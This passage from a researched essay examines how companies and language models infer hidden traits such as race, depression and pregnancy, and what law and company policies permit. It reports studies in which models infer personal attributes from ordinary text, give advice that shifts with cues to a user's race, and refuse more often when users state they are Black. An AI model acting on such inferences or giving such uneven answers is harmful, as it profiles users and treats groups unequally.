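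Delays in recording race can also distort measured disparities. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that in American health records, where staff sometimes add a patient's race long after a visit, some disparities look smaller until the records are complete. It also warns that inferring the missing entries doesn't fully solve the problem.

A trusted outsider, such as Airbnb's partner, can keep the inferences away from the people who make decisions. This need not make the estimates less accurate, but it doesn't improve them, and the outsider still has to infer each person's race. If the outsider shares only pooled results, the company also can't check individual inferences for errors.

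Encryption can let two organisations combine their data without seeing each other's records, and it needn't change the result. Aggregating records, or adding noise as differential privacy does, makes the result less precise, especially for small groups.

### European permission to look for bias

A European company that wants to infer race, health or sexual orientation for an audit needs an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. The AI Act originally provided one only to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to the providers and users of all AI systems. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities responded in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary and with a clearly limited scope.

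The extension became law in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP. The regulation describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds for an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The proposal to amend the GDPR is separate, and Parliament is still considering it.

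The new permission, the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, applies only if processing the data is strictly necessary and the company meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse by technical means and protects the data with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
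- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't do.

For AI systems that aren't high-risk, and for organisations that use high-risk systems they didn't develop, the bias must also be likely to endanger health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article doesn't require them to look for bias.

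These conditions deal well with reuse but could hinder other safeguards. The ban on sharing might rule out an outside partner like Airbnb's, unless the partner counts as part of the company's own operation. The permission covers only bias in AI systems, so it probably wouldn't cover a study of human hosts. And if enough people would state the trait voluntarily, a company would struggle to show that inferring it was strictly necessary.

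Our lender could perhaps rely on Article 4a if it used AI to approve loans and wanted to check whether the software rejected people with depression more often. It would then have a reason to create the flags, but it couldn't keep them indefinitely or let loan officers see them.

### If the inference is itself a wrong

Someone who thinks it is never permissible to infer a trait without consent must reject all of these audits except those based on self-report. This position is consistent, but it would leave some discrimination undetected, often against the people whose privacy it protects. The Urban Institute's *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021) warns that failing to break data down by race can do considerable harm to people of colour.

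A more plausible view is that the audits infringe people's rights for a good enough reason. Rumbold and Wilson allow for this by distinguishing infringing a right from violating it. The auditor should then infringe the right as little as possible, by asking people about the trait where that works and keeping only the pooled results, much as Article 4a requires. This view doesn't excuse the lender's unread flag, which serves no purpose. But anyone who holds it must accept that inferring a hidden trait can be permissible, and must justify scoring people who would rather do without the audit.

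Rumbold and Wilson could also argue that many audits for race involve no infringement, because on their view the duty covers only information that one has reason to think a person wants to keep private. A guest who puts her photograph on her profile usually isn't hiding her apparent race. That argument wouldn't cover an audit for depression or sexual orientation.

Munch's account of inquiry is harder to reconcile with the audits. Airbnb wants to know the overall rate at which hosts accept Black guests, but its partner still has to ask what race each guest appears to be. On Munch's account, that inquiry could violate a right even if Airbnb never learns the answer. Pooling and encryption limit what people can find out afterwards, which fully addresses an objection to being known but not an objection to the inquiry itself.

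People who think beliefs can wrong us have less reason to object, at least while the audit only computes totals, because nobody needs to form a belief about whether Ms Smith is Black to add 0.79 to a sum. The difficulty comes when the CFPB has to decide whether to send her compensation. It could treat 0.79 as enough evidence that she is Black, or it could ask her, and by then the possibility of compensation would give her a reason to answer.

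## What language models infer from text, and whether it changes their answers

A large language model can estimate many traits from ordinary writing, although nobody designed it to. The lender, by contrast, needed software designed to detect depression, and an auditor who estimates race from surnames needs census tables.

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Training on an enormous number of documents adjusts its internal settings slightly after each prediction, making the word that actually came next more probable. People's words depend partly on who they are, so a model predicts better if it uses clues about the writer.

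Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a commuter who complains online about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", which is a manoeuvre that drivers make mainly in Melbourne. Suppose the next word has a 5% chance of being "tram" if the commuter lives in Melbourne and a 0.5% chance if she lives anywhere else. An ideal predictor would weight these figures by how likely each place is:

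P(w | x) = Σ P(w | x, z) × P(z | x)

Here x is the text so far, w is the next word, z is where the writer lives, and the sum covers every possible z. If 1% of writers live in Melbourne and nothing in the text suggests that this writer does, the chance of "tram" is about 0.55%. If the hook turn raises the chance that the writer lives in Melbourne to 90%, the chance of "tram" rises to about 4.6%. To predict "tram" with that 4.6% probability, a model has to respond to the hook turn much as if it had inferred where the writer lives, though it needn't calculate P(z | x) as a separate step.

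*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers can infer some sensitive traits from Reddit comments, and suggests that large models may learn the same correlations without anyone training them to. Anyone can also paste a stranger's posts into a chatbot and ask how old the writer is.

### The clues in a short message

Suppose someone sends a chatbot this invented message:

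> Can you help me word an email to my manager? I've used up my sick days since the clocks went back, and the new tablets make the early shift really hard. I can't drop to four days with the rent going up again, and Mum can only do the school run on Tuesdays.

The writer doesn't state her age, country, income or illness, but the message contains clues to all of them.

| Clue | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
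|---|---|---|
| "Mum", "school run", "tablets" | She lives in Britain or Ireland | She may have moved abroad |
| A child at school | She is between about 25 and 50 | The child could be a younger brother |
| An early shift and a rising rent | She is a tenant on a modest income | Some shift workers earn a lot |
| Sick days and new tablets | She has a continuing illness | The tablets could be for an allergy |
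| Trouble since the clocks went back | The illness is worse in winter, as depression can be | The timing may be a coincidence |

None of these clues is strong, but they add up. Suppose one person in ten has depression, so the odds are 1 to 9. If running out of sick days in winter is twice as common among people with depression, and starting tablets that make mornings hard is three times as common, the odds for someone with both clues become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, the same as for the lender's flag. The calculation treats the two clues as independent. They aren't quite, since many illnesses cause both, so the true figure would be lower.

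Dates in a text can reveal the writer's age. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses a passage in which the writer mentions the Industrial Area, a well-known district of Doha, and recalls coming home from school in 2010 to watch a sports ceremony. An attacker could conclude that the writer lives in Doha and is now about 28 to 33.

People are bad at spotting such clues. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, participants did only a little better than chance at judging what a model could infer from a text.

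### The first large test

Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments themselves and recorded up to eight traits for each person: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They also rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it had been to work out. They could use web searches to work out the hardest ones. They then gave the comments to nine language models and compared the models' guesses with the 1,066 labels they had rated as at least fairly certain.

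GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Larger models did better than smaller ones. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and took about 1/240 of the time. After a commercial tool removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

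The test established that a model can cheaply make inferences that take a careful reader much longer. It is weaker evidence that those inferences are true, because the labels came from readers of the same comments. If a reader and GPT-4 both took a male nurse for a woman, the guess counted as correct. The test also covered only traits that a reader had managed to find, in forums chosen because people there tend to reveal such things. About a quarter of the original labels had the lowest difficulty rating, and in many of these the writer had more or less stated the answer. The 85.5% therefore can't be read as the chance that GPT-4 would be right about a random Reddit user. The eight traits also did not include health, religion or politics.

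### Synthetic people and real ones

Staab and colleagues kept their real profiles private to protect the people in them, which left other researchers with little data to test on. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues say this shortage has held the field back. To address it, they made SynthPAI, a collection of comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. Much of the later work relies on it.

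The labels in a synthetic test are correct because the researchers choose each person's traits before a model writes the text. But a model writing as a 60-year-old may include more hints about age than a real 60-year-old would, or rely on the same stereotypes as the model that guesses the traits.

Results also vary widely on the same synthetic test, SynthPAI. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o got 86.7% of traits right with the paper's own method and 88.7% with the simpler method of Staab and colleagues. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 60.7%, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as its main model. *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports around 50% on open-source models before applying a defence that rewrites the text. The choice of model probably explains only part of the gap, because Khan and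 colleagues also used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted answers that were right at a coarser level, such as the correct country when the label was a city.

Tests on real people are harder to run and differ mainly in where the labels come from. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), two of the researchers judged GPT-4's guesses about Reddit users and agreed with 85% to 100% of them, depending on GPT-4's confidence. This again tests whether a guess looks plausible to a reader.

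Khan and colleagues studied 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex in tags beside their usernames. After removing comments that stated these traits directly, the researchers inferred age correctly for 80.8% of the users and sex for 88.5%. The typical guess about age cited only 2.6% of a user's comments. When GPT-4o was given just the cited comments, it got 51.9% of the traits right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random comments. Much of the accuracy came from a few revealing comments, but the rest of a user's history added a good deal.

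### What chatbot conversations reveal

People write differently to a chatbot than on a public forum. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who reported their age and country in a survey. They removed every message that an AI filter flagged as stating a personal trait, then used Meta's Llama 3.3 to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

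Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They gave Kimi K2.6, a recent Chinese model, one conversation at a time from a collection whose participants had described themselves. Kimi had to choose one option for each of seven traits, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Both studies report versions of F1, a score that combines precision (how many of the people a model puts in a group really belong there) with recall (how many members of the group it finds):

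F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The useful comparison is with a program that ignores the text and puts everyone in the commonest group.

| Text | Trait | Model's score | Commonest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ChatGPT history | Country | 86 | 26 |
| | Gender | 76 | 52 |
| | Age bracket | 51 | 23 |
| One conversation | English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| | Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
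| | Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| | Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| | Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| | Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| | Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

When Kimi inferred seven traits from one conversation, it beat a program that always gives the same answer on only two of them. For ethnicity, Kimi scored 68.4 and the program scored 73.2.

The amount of text probably explains only part of the contrast. Zaman and Garimella found that for at least half of the users whose gender or country the model got right, it had reached its final answer after the first 5% of their history. Country was also easier to infer in their study because Brazilians often write in Portuguese.

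Llama's errors in Zaman and Garimella's study were systematic. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, placed none of the 59 people over 45 in the right age bracket, and put many Nigerians and Pakistanis in America or Britain. In its explanations, it took technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of someone young. Models' explanations don't always reflect how they reached their answers, but these fit the errors. A woman in Lagos who writes software is therefore harder to identify than a man there who does, and more likely to end up with a false profile.

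Fewer studies test the traits that Article 9 of the GDPR protects. Zaman and Garimella also inferred religion and voting preference from the ChatGPT histories of 212 of their Indian participants, with scores of 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference. The score for religion may mean little, because a program that always answered "Hindu" would also score 0.71 if 80% of the participants were Hindu, which is roughly the share in India as a whole.

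*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of the 2,166 details it inferred from 240 synthetic conversations. For mental-health details alone, the figure was 74.6%. With three guesses, overall accuracy rose to 94.3%, but some questions had so few possible answers that three guesses nearly covered them. The people in these conversations were already discussing their mental health, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model could detect depression in someone asking for a recipe.

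The evidence on this question is thin. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade and found that fewer than 8% dealt with inferring traits, gathering scattered public information, or leaks through AI agents. Most of the models in the tests are also older or smaller than the best ones now available, which would probably do better.

### Reading a trait from inside the model

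In all these experiments, someone asked the model to guess. A person who wants help with an email to her manager hasn't asked for a guess, so any inference would be in the calculations that produce the reply. As a model processes a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Researchers use a probe to look for traits in the activations.

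To build a probe for age, they run many conversations through the model, record the activations at some layer, and label each conversation with the user's real age group. They then train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe estimates the probability that a user is, say, over 45 as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that says how much each activation counts, and b is a constant. If the probe works on people it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about age in a form that is easy to read.

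In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used such probes to build a dashboard for an open chatbot. It showed the probes' estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them. The probes were accurate, but the team had trained them on synthetic conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues have since tried the method on real conversations, with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In the models' later layers, their probes usually did better than guessing, though not by much. On tasks with two groups of equal size, the best probes scored around 70, compared with about 50 for random guessing. As with Kimi, English proficiency was the easiest trait to detect.

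Suppose a much better probe could detect from the activations that the woman with the early shift has depression. This still wouldn't show that the model's reply depends on that information. Imagine a model with only two activations, whose reply depends on the first while the probe uses the second. Changing the second would reverse the probe's prediction without changing the reply.

The probe may also have learned something other than the trait. Younger people in Neplenbroek and colleagues' data talk more about looking for work, so a probe for age could succeed by detecting conversations about jobs. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be spread across the activations in a way that a simple classifier can't detect.

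A trait that a probe can read from a model's activations may not be an inference by the model at all. The lender's spending records also contained information about depression before anyone ran the software, but the records had not inferred it. If the model does nothing with a pattern in its activations, that pattern is more like the spending records than like the flag, and the researcher using the probe makes the inference.

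To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change it. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, did this with Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and estimated how much each feature f contributes to an answer y:

effect of f = log p(y | f) − log p(y | do(f = 0))

The researchers measured a feature's effect by setting it to zero and recording how much less likely the answer became. They had the model match names to racial groups, which it did with 94.9% accuracy, and also match occupations to racial groups, which can only reflect stereotypes. When they switched off the features that contributed most to the name task, the stereotyping of occupations fell by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%.

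So a model can still recognise race while relying on it less. But the separation was incomplete, since another choice of features cut accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reduced the stereotyping. The experiment also used lists of names and jobs, so we can't tell from it what happens when a model advises someone whose race it might have inferred.

### Changing only the signs of identity

The cue-swap test examines only a model's answers, not its internal workings. Researchers add a cue about the user's identity to a request, such as a question about what salary to ask for. They then swap that cue for another, keep the request the same, and compare the answers. Because a model's answers often vary at random, researchers repeat this over many requests and measure the average difference.

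In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models judged people who wrote in African American English less favourably than people who wrote in standard American English, even though the prompts never mentioned race. Hofmann also worked on a much larger successor, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). Its 14.8 million prompts asked for advice on health, pay or the law, using questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. The researchers signalled that a user was Black or white through a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation with a real user, or a note in the model's memory such as "User is a Black male".

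The cue used to signal a user's race affected the models' answers more than the race itself. For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved a model's answer from its answer without one. These shifts were almost the same for the Black and white versions of a single cue, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.66 for two different cues to the same race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, one cue made the answers more favourable to Black users and another made them less favourable. On legal questions this happened even with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models. A study that used only one cue could easily have reported the effect in the wrong direction.

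Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.3% of Black users when the memory note stated their race, but only 9.7% when dialect signalled it and fewer than 2% when an earlier conversation did. In seven of the nine combinations, the race a model guessed helped to predict its advice, and usually mattered more than the race the researchers had signalled. GPT-5.2's advice on pay differed by about $1,239 between users it took to be Black and users it took to be white. This is some evidence that models act on their inferences, though the same wording could have influenced the guess and the advice separately.

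The third model, OLMo 2, never guessed that a user who wrote in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. It seems to have responded to the wording itself, so a difference in advice isn't enough to show that a model made an inference about the user. OLMo 2 may have registered the user's race in some way that the question didn't reveal, but the results can be explained without this.

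Neplenbroek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about earlier conversations. They added an unrelated request for advice to real chats and compared the answers across groups of users. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. The gap between two individual conversations could reach $20,000. The main cause was the subject of the chat. Recommendations were higher for people who had discussed luxury travel and lower for those who had been looking for a job or watching their budget.

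A group can still do worse this way. Younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. The competitor lender's approval rule had a similar effect, rejecting people with depression without ever identifying them.

Questions with one-word or one-number answers can't show everything a cue changes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared more than 24,000 longer responses from two open models on sensitive subjects. The models refused more often when a profile stated that the user was Black. They almost never refused when the user wrote in a dialect such as African American English or Singlish, and they answered more frankly than they did for users of standard English. The same person could therefore get more guarded answers by stating her identity than by writing in her dialect.

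### When the answer should depend on the user

An inference about the user can change an answer for the better. If the woman with the early shift is probably ill, a chatbot might suggest an email asking for a later start, which would be better than the one she requested. Someone who writes in hesitant English may want simpler sentences. Companies call this personalisation, and it is a large part of why assistants are useful.

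A cue-swap test can detect such differences, but deciding which ones are justified requires a standard for what each user ought to get. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) takes questions from an online support forum for people with eating disorders and asks them with and without a short biography of the user. The biographies vary the user's vulnerability to an eating disorder, body mass index, gender and race. Tips on cutting calories could be harmless for most people and dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia, so a model that gave both the same reply would fail one of them. It is much harder to see why the reply should change with the user's race.

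The same inference can make one part of an answer better, perhaps by shortening the sentences, and another part worse. *Safer for Whom?* describes an earlier experiment in which models answered factual questions less accurately when a profile said the user had poor English, had little education or lived outside the United States.

Whether adaptation works also depends on how the model learns who the user is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six ways of conveying the same identity, from a plain statement to a real conversation history, and finds that they lead to different results. A developer who tests personalisation with stated profiles may therefore learn little about how the model treats users who don't state their identity.

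The woman's employer or insurer could keep a guess about her health in a file and never use it. A chatbot is less likely to leave such a guess unused, because answers that ignored her illness would usually be less helpful.

### Whether the answer really stays the same

The lender's flag could go unused because the lender's rule for approving loans didn't include it. A language model's inference can also go unused. Someone can ask GPT-4o to profile a Reddit user, file the result and never look at it again. The arguments philosophers and lawyers have made about the flag all apply to that profile with little change.

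A chatbot has no separate field for a trait it infers during a conversation, and no rule that excludes it. The model's later layers process the same activations from which a probe can read the trait. They may ignore that information, but someone has to test this for each trait, model and type of request. Telling the model to ignore the trait doesn't ensure that it will. When Neplenbroek and colleagues told their models not to base advice on the user's characteristics, the differences between groups shrank only for political questions.

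Evidence from real conversations suggests that race and gender have a small effect, on average, on the answers to simple requests for advice. A gap of $360 is less than half a percent of an $80,000 salary. But individual changes can cancel out in an average. If a model infers that some users are women and therefore recommends $1,000 more to half of them and $1,000 less to the other half, the average difference is zero even though the inference changed the advice each woman received.

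Even if an inference harms nobody until it is used, a chatbot's inferences may not be harmless, since they may be affecting its answers unnoticed. But unequal answers aren't enough to show that an inference caused them, since OLMo 2 gave unequal answers without any inference that the researchers could detect. To test whether an inference affects a reply, researchers would have to remove what a model has registered about a user's race or health, keep everything else the user wrote, and see whether the reply changed. Shan and Mueller's experiment comes closest, but switching off the features for one trait sometimes disturbed the others.

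Researchers have barely studied whether inferring a health condition changes a model's answers. No published cue-swap test on the scale of Tonneau and colleagues' compares the advice a chatbot gives to people who seem depressed with the advice it gives to people who don't. If the woman with the early shift asked the same chatbot a week later what salary to ask for in a new job, nobody could tell her whether the tablets had affected the figure it suggested.

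## What rules can be set for models that infer from almost any text

Over the past week, a woman has told a chatbot that she feels sick every morning, has gone off coffee and wants to know which soft cheeses are safe to eat. She hasn't mentioned being pregnant. Now she asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. Doctors generally advise against ibuprofen in pregnancy, particularly from about 20 weeks, so a chatbot that inferred she might be pregnant could give her better advice.

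Lawmakers or developers could set a limit at any of five points: what the model can infer, what its activations contain, what it tells the user, what the company stores about her, and what anyone uses the inference for. An early limit prevents more inferences than a late one, but it is harder to check and deprives the user of more useful advice.

### What the model is able to infer

Ogbogu (2026) argues in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* that privacy law should govern what a model can infer as well as what data a company holds. Companies that deploy models at scale would have to test whether those models can infer health, politics, income and similar traits from ordinary conversations, and publish risk assessments subject to independent review. Ogbogu doubts that rights to correct or delete data are enough, because a model stores what it has learned as patterns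 spread across its internal settings, and editing them often leaves recoverable traces.

An auditor could run such a test on text written by people whose traits the auditor already knows. The test could show that a model can infer pregnancy, but it could hardly show that the model can't, because a differently worded request might get the answer.

Publishing the results would have little downside for users, but removing the ability would have a large one, because a model that couldn't connect morning nausea with pregnancy also couldn't help a woman who asked outright whether she might be pregnant. Yan and colleagues accept that developers can't weaken a model's reasoning without making it less useful, and conclude that users often have to protect themselves.

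### What the activations contain

A developer could leave the model's knowledge alone and try to remove the trait while the model processes the woman's messages. Suppose a linear probe reads pregnancy from the activations h using the weights w. The developer can replace h with

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

Then w·h′ = w·h − w·h = 0 for every user, so this probe gives everyone the same probability of being pregnant. A different probe might still find the trait elsewhere in the activations. Her words about nausea and cheese also remain in the conversation, so later layers may be able to infer the pregnancy from them again.

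Only someone with access to the activations could check compliance, which for most commercial models means the developer or an inspector it lets in. If the edit worked, it would also remove the information the model needs to warn her about ibuprofen. The method makes more sense for traits that should never affect an answer, such as race in a question about salaries, but even then, testing whether the answers differ is easier.

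### What the model tells the user

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for how its models should behave, discourages unsolicited personal comments. In one example, a user appears on video in traditional dress and asks for dinner recipes. OpenAI wants the model to ask which cuisines the user likes, and considers it "presumptuous and potentially offensive" to choose recipes from the culture that the clothes suggest. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but according to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do.

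A chatbot that congratulated the woman on her pregnancy would go against this guideline. A chatbot could still mention that ibuprofen isn't usually suitable in pregnancy, either because it inferred that she might be pregnant or because it gives everyone that warning. Suppose 1,000 people ask about ibuprofen, 50 of them are pregnant, and the chatbot warns only those it thinks are pregnant. If it detects 80% of the pregnancies and wrongly thinks 10% of the other users are pregnant, it warns 40 pregnant people, misses 10, and gives 95 people a warning they don't need.

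Warning everyone reaches all 50 without guessing anything about anyone. But ibuprofen can also be risky for people with stomach ulcers, kidney disease or asthma, and if every answer covered every such case, users might stop reading. The chatbot could instead ask, as a pharmacist does, though the user would have to send one more message.

Limits on a model's replies are the easiest to check, because anyone can send it test conversations and read what comes back. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report for the model, includes a "first-person fairness" evaluation, which tests fairness towards the person using the chatbot. But a model can pass a test of its answers and still have inferred something it doesn't mention. If it infers that the woman is pregnant when her nausea comes from an ulcer, she can't correct the mistake unless the reply reveals it.

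Her manager might also paste her messages into the chatbot and ask whether she is pregnant. OpenAI tells its models not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people. It also tells them to classify text that a user supplies, even if the result would otherwise be off limits, so the manager could present the question as a classification task. But that exception covers only material drawn from the text itself. Her messages don't mention a pregnancy, so the model should probably refuse.

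### What the company stores

In August 2026, Anthropic changed how its chatbot Claude carries information between conversations. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, race, religion and politics, even if the user brings them up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Users can choose to allow this storage, and can see, edit or delete what Claude has stored.

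A chatbot with this default could use the woman's clues today but no longer have them next month, when she starts a new conversation about acne. That could matter, because some acne drugs can seriously harm a fetus. She can avoid this by turning storage on, if she is willing to have her health information on file.

A ban on storing information about certain subjects doesn't stop ordinary notes from revealing it. "Avoids soft cheese" and "has given up coffee" could both pass as notes about food, but together they may suggest that a user is pregnant. To check for this, an auditor could give many users' stored profiles to another model and ask it which users are pregnant. If it did much better than guessing from the base rate, the profiles would still be revealing pregnancies.

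Colorado requires companies to delete sensitive inferences within hours unless the person explicitly consents to storage, according to an IAPP article by Jennifer Dickey, an American privacy lawyer. Under this rule, a chatbot could use a guess about pregnancy to answer the question about ibuprofen, as long as the company deleted the guess soon afterwards. An inspector could check the company's databases far more easily than a model's activations. But the company would still have the conversation and could make the same guess again, just as our lender could rerun its software.

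Companies must also tell people about these inferences. Dickey thinks this requirement is unworkable when a company knows someone only through other people's data. If the woman's sister had described the symptoms to the chatbot, the company wouldn't know whom to tell.

Promises about inference can cover less than they seem to. In a version of its privacy policy archived by ConductAtlas, OpenAI promises not to process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". This limits only the data OpenAI may draw inferences from, so inferring a pregnancy from a question about cheese wouldn't break the promise if the question isn't sensitive data.

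### What anyone may use the inference for

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using its models to classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and list "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. They also prohibit customers from automating important decisions about credit, insurance or employment without human review.

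Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, much as the EU's AI Act does. If a customer uses Anthropic's models to recommend whether to grant a loan, a qualified person must review the recommendation and the customer must tell the applicant that AI was involved.

Suppose our lender asked an OpenAI model to look for signs of depression in applicants' emails and then ignored the results. The lender would probably break OpenAI's rules as soon as the model flagged an applicant. If the lender used an Anthropic model instead, Anthropic's ban on biometric categorisation wouldn't apply, because emails aren't biometric data. Its rules on credit wouldn't apply either, because they concern recommendations that someone uses. But Anthropic also forbids customers to collect health data without permission, and that rule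 might cover the flags.

OpenAI's ban applies to what customers do with its models, and hardly seems aimed at what ChatGPT works out about the woman to answer her. OpenAI can look for customers who ask a model to sort people by religion or health, but it can't see what they do with the answers. It may also be unable to tell a lender checking itself for discrimination from one that wants to discriminate, although it can make exceptions for particular partners. A customer who wants to avoid all these rules can download an open model and run it privately.

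A limit on use takes the least away from the woman. The company could let the chatbot use its guess to answer her question, but not let anyone use the guess to choose advertisements or raise her insurance premium. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study made a similar distinction between the chatbot and advertisers.

### Inferring age in order to protect

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18, with a rollout in the EU to follow (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals including how long an account has existed, when the user is active and what age the user has stated. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the general topics a user discusses can also count.

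If ChatGPT predicts that a user is under 18, it restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also shows the user no advertisements. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up.

An adult the system mistakes for a teenager can verify their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age, so someone who dislikes being profiled can stop the inference only by proving their age. Many users object to having to give more personal details to correct the mistake, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

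OpenAI accepts that its predictions are imperfect, and even a fairly accurate system would misclassify many adults as minors. Suppose a service has a million users, 10% of them under 18. If the system detects 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it restricts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it restricts are adults.

The system also estimates the age of the other 855,000 adults, but it doesn't use the inference to change how it treats them. Most of them seem to have little to complain about, since they have usually told the company their age already and few keep it secret. Anyone who opposes all inference without consent must either oppose this system too or accept that protecting teenagers justifies it.

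OpenAI also does some of what Wachter and Mittelstadt want from controllers. It describes the signals it uses, explains the purpose, and gives users a way to correct or object to the result. Under their proposal, it would also have to show that the predictions are reliable.

The same design would be much more worrying if it were used to detect pregnancy. A company that searched every conversation for signs of pregnancy, even to protect users from dangerous medicines, would create a list that employers and advertisers would want.

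### When almost any text is health data

European law may apply to the woman's messages before a model infers anything from them. The Court of Justice reads Article 9 broadly, so her questions about cheese and ibuprofen could count as health data, as could almost any long conversation. If conversations are stored unsorted, a single such message could bring all of them under the article's ban.

The company would then need explicit consent, or another exception, for nearly everything users type. It can ask the woman for consent when she opens an account, but it can't ask the sister whose miscarriage she mentions.

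Regulators have said more about training data than about conversations. In May 2024 the European Data Protection Board's taskforce on ChatGPT suggested that filtering sensitive data out of material from the web could help. In an opinion on AI models that December, the Board repeated the Court's rule on mixed datasets but didn't analyse how Article 9 applies. The exception for AI in the Council's May draft of the Digital Omnibus wouldn't cover what users type. Dickey, writing for the IAPP, says regulators treat a predicted health condition as health data. That covers a guess once it is recorded, but leaves open whether the text behind it is also health data.

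Filters can remove a message stating that someone is pregnant, but they are much less useful against indirect clues, as Zaman and Garimella's results from filtered ChatGPT histories show.

The Court's judgment on athletes' doping bans may help companies, because it suggests that a remote possibility of inferring something about health isn't enough for Article 9 to apply. A regulator could decide that one question about cheese reveals too little to count, while a week of messages like the woman's reveals enough. But to follow that rule, the company would have to estimate how likely each user is to be pregnant, which is the kind of inference Article 9 is supposed to discourage.

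A simpler rule would apply Article 9 only when a company records a guess about someone's health or sets out to make one. Companies could obey it without analysing every message. However, the Court has held that the company's intention doesn't matter, so legislators would probably have to change the law.

### What each position asks for

The main positions in the debate would treat the woman's case differently:

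| | Answering her question | Keeping the guess on file | Passing it to an advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy right against inferring | Ask her, or warn everyone | Not without her consent | Not without her consent |
| Inference Principle | The chatbot may infer | Doesn't violate her privacy | May be wrong for other reasons |
| Right to reasonable inferences | The company must be able to justify inferring | Needs a reason of its own | Needs a reason that would be hard to give |
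| Outcome-only view | Whatever gives the best advice | Fine unless it leads to worse results | Wrong if it leads to worse treatment |

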